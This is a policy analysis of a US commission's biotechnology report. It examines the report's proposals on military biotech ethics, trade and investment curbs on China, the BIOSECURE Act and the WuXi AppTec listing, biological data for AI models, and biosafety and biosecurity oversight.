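The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and later joined the treaty that bans them, but neither step settles what the military may do to its own troops. A treatment might keep soldiers alert for longer, for example, but there would still be questions about whether they could refuse it, whether the effects would wear off, and whether it might alter genes that they pass on to their children.

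The Commission wants Congress to order the Pentagon to write ethical principles on such questions, and on technologies that could affect the environment. The Pentagon would consult industry, universities and the public, and model the principles on five for military AI that one of its advisory boards published. The Commission ranks this as a "must" but doesn't say what the principles should be. It could at least have recommended a ban on heritable changes, which seems simple enough. It proposes no budget for writing the principles, but asks for $200 million to include biotechnology in war games, which could simulate enhanced soldiers.

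### Restrictions on trade and investment

Several of the measures against China would begin by collecting information. The Commission wants public companies that are above a certain size and work in technologies critical to security to report each year whether they depend on a single supplier in a "country of concern". These reports should give better evidence of dependence on China than the trade-group survey the commissioners cite.

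The commission also wants to strengthen the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can block foreign purchases of American companies. The committee's authority would extend to new facilities, and to joint ventures that the foreign partner doesn't control, if a country of concern is involved. In 2022 the committee decided that it had no jurisdiction over a Chinese company's purchase of 370 acres near an Air Force base in North Dakota. The committee would also have to consider whether an investor is gaining control of a supply chain through a series of deals, and it would review investors from trusted allies faster.

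Broader jurisdiction would not have prevented every loss. The committee reviewed the Chinese firm Huafon's 2022 purchase of DuPont's biomaterials business and approved it with limits on the transfer of intellectual property. The Commission says Huafon obtained the intellectual property anyway, which suggests weak enforcement.

The commission wants rules to ensure that US investment in China doesn't support dangerous biotechnology. At first, investors would only have to notify the Treasury, which would report to Congress after a year. Starting with notification is sensible because the value of about 20 percent of US investment deals in China is undisclosed.

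The outbound investment rules Congress enacted in the fiscal 2026 defense act cover computer chips, AI, quantum technology, high-performance computing and hypersonic systems, but not biotechnology, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update*. The Treasury can add biotechnology by regulation, and its final rules are due by March 13, 2027. A bill introduced in the House in June 2026 and in the Senate in August would add biotechnology by law and extend the investment review to licensing deals. American companies now get many promising Chinese drugs through such deals, so a rule meant to keep money from Chinese firms could also prevent American patients from getting those drugs.

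The Commission is most cautious about export controls. Its example is the October 2022 limits on selling advanced chip technology to China, many of which apply to every buyer in the country. The Commission explains that such controls work best when a few countries make something essential and all agree to withhold it. Chip production depends on extremely specialized machines, which China can't easily replace because they come from a small number of allied countries.

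Much of the value in biotechnology lies in skilled people, data, intellectual property and industrial know-how, which are hard to keep from crossing borders. Governments can control some equipment, but the commissioners expect this to gain less time than the chip controls did. They therefore ask the Department of Commerce only to consider country-wide controls on specific, highly sophisticated items, and to remove controls that stop working. This caution seems right, but it means their plan to slow China down depends heavily on depriving Chinese companies of customers and investors.

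### The BIOSECURE Act

The commissioners wanted Congress to stop companies that work with the Pentagon, the energy and health departments or the intelligence agencies from using certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers. The ban would cover suppliers on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", those on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and any others the president named.

A version of this, usually called the BIOSECURE Act, became law on December 18, 2025, as section 851 of the fiscal 2026 defense act. The House had approved the defense act 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

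The law covers more agencies than the commissioners asked for, but less of each company's work. No federal agency may buy equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", and contractors and grant recipients may not use them in federally funded work, as Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026) explains. "Equipment or services" includes software, data storage and consulting, according to Latham & Watkins' *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law Limiting Grants With Biotechnology Companies of Concern*. But a drug company can keep using a Chinese contractor designated as a company of concern for work that involves no federal contract, grant or loan.

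Payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, don't bring a company under the ban, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIOSECURE Act enacted to restrict U.S. transactions with "companies of concern"*. This is probably the most important limit for drugmakers, since it lets them keep selling patients in those programs drugs made by a listed contractor. The ban also has exceptions for certain intelligence activities, health care overseas and declared public health emergencies. An agency head can grant a waiver if the Office of Management and Budget approves and Congress is notified.

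Earlier versions of the bill named five Chinese companies, but the final law names none, as Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) points out. The names had been a major reason for the industry's opposition, particularly that of WuXi AppTec, according to FDA Law Blog's *WuXi AppTec's 1260H Listing Brings the BIOSECURE Act Back to Center Stage* (2026).

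OMB will publish the list instead and can add a company in two main ways. It can add one that is on the Pentagon's list if it finds that the company is involved in biotechnology. It can also add a biotechnology company that it finds is a security risk and is controlled by, or acting for, a foreign adversary's government.

The first list is due by December 18, 2026. Greenberg Traurig calculates that if officials use all the time the law allows, they will revise the federal purchasing rules by June 2028 and the ban will start that August or September, after the Commission's three years have run out. Existing contracts generally get another five years, into 2033. This grace period doesn't cover suppliers that were already on the Pentagon's list when the act became law, including BGI and MGI, a maker of sequencing machines. Starting June 30, 2027, an older law will also bar the Pentagon from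 buying goods or services that include those of a company on its list, anywhere in the supply chain.

WuXi AppTec was not on the Pentagon's list when the act passed. The Pentagon added it on June 8, 2026, citing indirect ownership by a Chinese state body and indirect ties to China's defense science agency and armed forces, according to Goodwin's *BIOSECURE Update 1260H List Released* (2026). The company sued within days, according to the South China Morning Post's *Biotech firm WuXi sues US over allegations it supports China's military* (2026).

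On August 7 a federal judge in Washington suspended the listing. The Pentagon had relied on a claim that a fund of China's state aviation company owned 5.32 percent of WuXi AppTec. Greenberg Traurig explains that 5.32 percent was the share of the fund's portfolio invested in WuXi AppTec. The fund owned about 0.001 percent of the company.

In November the Pentagon removed WuXi AppTec from its list "without prejudice to relisting", according to the official notice quoted in Zhang (2026), *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. OMB can still name WuXi AppTec without using the Pentagon's list, and it could add other WuXi companies, as Inside Government Contracts' *What the Updated 1260H List Means for Biotechnology Procurement* (2026) notes. The summary of Barrie (2026), *Pentagon drops WuXi AppTec from Chinese military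 company list*, therefore goes too far in stating that the company will no longer face any US national security repercussions.

The government's case against WuXi AppTec, which the commissioners call the new Huawei, failed on basic facts when it was tested in public. The ruling was preliminary, though, and the Pentagon may return with better evidence, so it doesn't show that the company is harmless.

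### The cost of leaving Chinese contractors

The main objection to the supplier ban is that it will make American drugs more expensive and slower to develop. Moving production of a biologic, a drug made with living cells, takes 12 to 24 months, according to Greenberg Traurig. Regulators must also approve the new site, and a move during the FDA's review of a drug can delay the decision. If OMB names a large contractor in December, many companies will compete for limited factory space, which will probably raise prices. American firms estimate they would need at least eight years to find alternatives to WuXi AppTec, according to the Commission.

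The law is already disrupting business, about two years before the ban. Within weeks of the June listing, customers and suppliers had canceled contracts with WuXi AppTec and moved programs to its competitors, according to evidence cited by the court. These moves suggest that companies can shift some work fairly quickly, and that the eight-year estimate applies to the hardest cases or to the industry as a whole. The evidence so far shows disrupted contracts and plausible causes of delay, but not how many drugs will arrive late or how much more they will cost.

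The commissioners reply that restrictions need to come with support at home. They want companies to have time to wind down their contracts, and they suggest that the Independence Investment Fund could help create a competitor to WuXi AppTec. They also want to pair export controls with help for American firms that lose sales.

The principle is right, but the budget doesn't follow it. Of the roughly $1.7 billion that the Commission requests for plants and manufacturing centers in these two pillars, almost $1.6 billion would go to industrial and military products. Only $120 million would go to drug manufacturing, for a center that develops new production methods. That center would be useful, but it couldn't replace WuXi AppTec. Contractors in the United States and allied countries may well expand to win the company's customers, but drug companies would then pay most of the cost of switching.

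## Biological data, artificial intelligence and safeguards

The fourth pillar, by far the most expensive, covers biological data, research centers and protection against misuse. The data proposals are modeled on AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most of its predictions are accurate to within the width of an atom, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

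DeepMind could train AlphaFold because biologists had spent decades depositing around 200,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank. Each entry had to meet strict rules on quality and on metadata, the notes that describe the data. The NSCEB argues that AI models for biology need large amounts of such data, much as chatbots needed the text of the internet, and that the United States is failing to collect and organize it. The commission expects that good enough models would let people program cells without knowing exactly how they work, and make decades' worth of breakthroughs in a few years.

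AlphaFold is better evidence for standards than for national advantage. As alexwasburne points out in *Data Deficits*, the Protein Data Bank is an international organization. Anyone can download its contents, and the team that made the best use of them was based in London. According to the national security site War on the Rocks, China also regularly imports data from America's public repositories, and the main difference between the two countries is how well they connect their data. A country that pays for better data may therefore help its rivals almost as much as itself.

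| Proposal | Lead agency | Cost over five years ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing on public lands | Department of the Interior | 355 |
| Cloud labs | National Science Foundation | 80 |
| Standards for AI-ready data | NIST | 890 (640 in an appendix) |
| Web of Biological Data | Department of Energy | 700 |
| Six Centers for Biotechnology | Department of Energy | 1,200 |
| Challenge: predictable engineering | Not named | 5,000 |
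| Challenge: scaling up production | Several | 490 |
| Biosafety and biosecurity | Department of Commerce | 1,040 |

### From samples to AI models

Researchers who want to combine biological datasets now have to find, clean and merge them by hand, and may need months to answer one question. The commissioners propose to fix this at every step, starting with the collection of samples.

The Department of the Interior would choose five national parks through a competition. Each park would need an inventory of its species, research questions suited to its environment, a plan for sampling and sequencing, and a plan for public education. After two years the department would add twenty parks, and later other federal land, such as national forests.

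This has a good precedent in a bacterium that biologists found in a Yellowstone hot spring in the 1960s, whose heat-resistant enzyme later made it practical to copy DNA quickly. But a genome sequence often doesn't reveal what the genes do. The commissioners distinguish molecular data, such as DNA sequences, from functional data, which describe what an organism does. Sequencing more wild species mostly adds molecular data. It might also be cheaper to start with the 800 million to 1 billion specimens in American natural history collections, which researchers have mostly left untouched.

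Cloud labs could supply more of the functional data. Scientists program experiments in these labs remotely, often for a fee, and machines do much of the work. The National Science Foundation would survey the existing labs, fund at least two new ones and then at least three more, and coordinate them as a network. If all $80 million went to five new labs, each would get $16 million, but the commissioners stress that such labs are expensive to build and staff. The public-lands project would get more than four times as much as the cloud labs, a split that should probably be reversed if the aim is to train AI models.

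NIST would then write standards for AI-ready data. At a minimum, the data would have to:

- work with the Web of Biological Data;
- be available to other software, through a standard interface, within a year of collection;
- carry machine-readable metadata so that others can reuse them;
- allow researchers to convert them to a common form and combine them with other datasets;
- include all controls and outputs;
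- be available in raw form.

NIST would spend two years writing the definition and testing whether it burdens researchers too much. Over the next three years, it would help researchers comply, complete cybersecurity frameworks and bring the requirement fully into force for large datasets, with case-by-case exemptions. The commissioners would write the requirement into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which seems too narrow because it covers government purchases, while agencies fund most university research through grants.

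The last step is the Web of Biological Data, a single entry point to all this material. A national laboratory would run it, starting with a few existing datasets and eventually connecting all biological data from federally funded work. It would also host new data and offer tools for analyzing them. Access would depend on how sensitive the data are. Medical records and human genomes would need tighter controls than plant genomes, and some farm and factory data might need protection as trade secrets. The commissioners leave most of these decisions to be made case by case.

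Congress has been slow to act on these ideas. In August 2025, Axios' *Sen. Todd Young readies AI biotech bill package* (2025) reported that Young was preparing four bills, which might pass quickly as part of larger legislation. Ten months later, NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) described the bills on public lands, cloud labs, data standards and the Web only as introduced, so they provided no money. The standards bill would set minimum requirements for federally funded research, which should cover grants. The Web bill would give a national laboratory one year to start a pilot and five years to finish the system.

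Federal agencies are already gathering biological data for AI under the Genesis Mission, a government program for AI in science. EBRC (2026), a consortium for engineering biology, warns that without coordinated governance these efforts could reproduce the fragmentation they are meant to fix. Congress may add to that fragmentation with a bill, described in Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026), that would have the Department of Energy sequence organisms from extreme or threatened sites. This work would overlap heavily with the Interior Department's proposed project.

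### Does AI still need specialized data?

AI has advanced a great deal since the commissioners wrote. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI showed that its general-purpose models can design new proteins using reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so those models and the data behind them are still useful.

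About 11 percent of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). Researchers had to make and test the proteins to find out which ones worked, and a protein that binds its target may still be useless as a drug. As designs become cheaper to produce, experiments become the scarce resource, which strengthens the case for cloud labs.

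In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) quoted a researcher who called the finding essentially the same as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Whoever deserves the credit, existing databases evidently still contain important things that nobody has published. But in early October nobody knew what the new system did, so functional data were missing here too.

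AI agents can probably also do much of the searching, cleaning and merging that now takes researchers months, but they can't recover an experiment's temperature if nobody wrote it down. NIST's rules for recording new data therefore look more valuable than any large effort to reformat old data.

### Making biology predictable

The commissioners want six Centers for Biotechnology, each with its own specialty. The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories would compete to host them. Researchers from universities and companies could use the centers' supercomputers and instruments, as they already do at the department's five nanoscience centers. The $1.2 billion would give each center $40 million a year for five years.

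The $5 billion challenge is much more ambitious. An electrical engineer can usually predict how a circuit will behave before building it, but a biologist who adds a gene to a microbe often has to build many versions and see which one works. The commissioners want to make engineering an organism similarly routine. They divide the problem into four parts:

- working out how genes produce physical traits;
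- developing more precise editing tools;
- building a "digital twin", a computer model that predicts what a real cell will do;
- finding early signs of whether a process will work at factory scale.

Part of the money would reward results. Each selected team would get basic funding, then more for reaching milestones, and a large award if it solved the problem. This could work well for something like the digital twin if officials can define success. The report doesn't specify which cell a team would have to model or how accurate the model must be.

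The Commission also names no lead agency for the $5 billion and gives no yearly budget. For the much smaller challenge on scaling up production, it suggests four agencies and sets out what each would spend over three years. It is odd that the report's most expensive proposal is so much less detailed. The Commission warns that less than $5 billion might be too little, but without a breakdown it is hard to see why $3 billion would fail.

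### Keeping sensitive data from China

The commissioners want Congress to prevent China from obtaining Americans' biological data in bulk. They worry that China could link people to their genetic information, learn about their health risks and use the data in military research.

The commissioners rely mainly on two measures from 2024. Executive Order 14117 restricts transactions that would give countries of concern access to Americans' sensitive personal data, including biological data, and the Justice Department writes the detailed rules. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act restricts sales by data brokers. The commissioners want Congress to question the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission about their progress and add new powers if necessary. They note that a later president can overturn an executive order and opponents can challenge it in court.

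Congress would also keep reviewing which data are sensitive. Scientists once thought data on gut microbes were harmless, but later found that such data can identify individuals. The proposal is sensible and modest, but it does little about openly published data on plants, microbes and proteins. Chinese developers can already download these data, and better standards would make them easier to use.

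Limiting the Web of Biological Data to Americans, the obvious remedy, would deprive American scientists of the kind of data that made AlphaFold possible if other countries responded by closing their own databases. The NSCEB describes the Web bill as serving "U.S. researchers", but it also wants data-sharing agreements with other countries. Those agreements would help, though the NSCEB doesn't explain how much of the Web should stay open to everyone else.

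Hackers could also steal the data. The commissioners therefore want the Department of Homeland Security to ensure that "critical infrastructure" covers biotechnology facilities and data. A bipartisan bill introduced in September 2026 would direct the department's cybersecurity agency to strengthen protection for these facilities and data, according to *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (Starks, 2026).

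### Protection against accidents and misuse

"Charting the Future of Biotechnology" addresses only those dangers and defenses that biotechnology creates. It leaves general biodefense to other bodies, because diseases can threaten the country even when biotechnology is not involved.

The commissioners criticize the government for relying on blunt tools such as the moratorium, a halt to research while people work out the rules. They write that sudden halts make innovators lose time, money and public trust, but their two examples don't support the point very well. Genetic engineers paused some of their work in the 1970s and spent years developing safety rules with the government, and a large American industry followed. After ChatGPT came out, an open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments, but the leading companies carried on.

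The Commission's criticism of regulating by list is stronger. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with listed organisms and toxins. A list is useful for known dangers, but it can't include an organism that nobody has made yet. The rules also change slowly. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on screening DNA orders and 10 years to modernize its oversight of certain high-risk research, including work on pathogens that could cause pandemics. Several agencies may inspect the same laboratory and ask the same questions. The government also doesn't routinely check whether its rules improve safety.

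The commissioners write that Congress "must" direct the executive branch to advance safe and responsible research, which is vague. As "one solution", they suggest a new body in the Department of Commerce, which the $1.04 billion would presumably fund. Its staff would test equipment for weaknesses, run a system for laboratories to report problems without blame, and fund safety tools, including machine learning to assess how worrying an unfamiliar DNA sequence is. They would also train biosafety workers, modernize the Select Agent Program, license high-containment laboratories and work on international standards. The commissioners don't divide the money among these tasks.

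A single agency could set consistent rules, and Congress would know whom to blame if they failed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), written by Sam Weiss Evans, a former Commission staff member, argues that such an agency could have introduced DNA screening in 18 months instead of two decades. That is only a guess, and a new agency would need time to hire experts and take over other agencies' powers. Placing it in the Commerce Department is also questionable. The commissioners like the department's "culture of promoting innovation", but its officials would sometimes have to refuse a license to an innovative laboratory.

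DNA synthesis, which means making physical DNA from a digital sequence, is a good point for a check because a company can examine both the order and the customer before shipping. In February 2025, federal screening standards were voluntary. The commissioners want the new body to enforce screening, but they don't specify which companies or machines a binding rule should cover.

The report offers even less on AI models. It encourages the "safe integration" of AI tools into research and recognizes that AI-powered protein design is making old policies obsolete, but it doesn't propose testing models for safety before companies release them. Its chart of scattered government activities includes an executive order on AI safety that President Trump had revoked in January 2025.

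### Better data and the risk of misuse

The Commission's plan would probably make misuse somewhat easier. The commissioners expect that people will soon engineer biology as easily as they now use computers, and some of those people will want to do harm. The type of data used to train a biological AI model also matters, because it is closely tied to what the model can do, including things that raise biosecurity concerns (Black, Webster and colleagues, 2026).

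The added risk depends on which data the government collects and shares. Linking plant genomes that are already public adds very little risk. Large, standardized datasets on what makes viruses more dangerous would add more, and under the proposed criteria, software could retrieve AI-ready data within a year of collection. Agencies could grant exemptions, and the Web of Biological Data would have access controls. But the commissioners define "sensitive biological data" as data that could identify a person or group, so virus data wouldn't qualify.

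This is a serious gap, but it should be fairly easy to fix. In *Leveraging Biological Data* (2024), the Commission promised to explore protection against "both intentional and inadvertent exploitation", but the final report deals mostly with privacy, trade secrets and China. EBRC wants a federal system of managed access that would open data to researchers while securing sensitive information against misuse. The Web could become that system if Congress added explicit rules for dangerous data. Better data would also help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, so keeping all of it closed would also do harm.

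*Deterrence by Resilience*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, proposes a much more detailed set of safeguards than the Commission's. It calls for a federal office to govern biological data, with tighter access to high-risk datasets. AI developers would have to disclose more about the biological data they use for training. The most capable models would need biosecurity tests before release and monitoring for misuse afterwards. Cloud labs would have to follow risk-based biosafety rules, whereas the Commission would fund new cloud labs without proposing specific checks on their users.

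The Belfer Center would also make DNA screening mandatory and base it on what a sequence does, so that screening could catch a dangerous sequence even if it resembled nothing on a list. Companies selling benchtop DNA synthesizers would have to verify their customers. The NSCEB cites the price of these machines, tens of thousands of dollars, as a sign of progress.

The Belfer plan answers the misuse problem better. The center acknowledges that it would cost companies more, and proposes incentives such as tax credits and protection from some lawsuits for those that comply. The plan also has limits. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, to which the emerging biotechnology commission left general biodefense, warns in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) that people can download open models, modify them and run them without any company's oversight, and that AI-designed sequences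 can evade traditional screening.

OpenAI's protein results make data controls look even weaker. If a general-purpose model can design proteins, restricting specialized datasets prevents less than it would have in 2025. Testing models and screening DNA orders become more important, and the Commission's proposals are least developed in those two areas.

Legislation on safeguards is at an early stage. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced in the Senate, would require the White House to identify gaps in oversight and plan how to consolidate it, which might lead to a new agency. The Federation of American Scientists paper calls the bill the first legislative step toward the Commission's proposal. In late June 2026, it said even limited screening measures were only starting to gain momentum in Congress.
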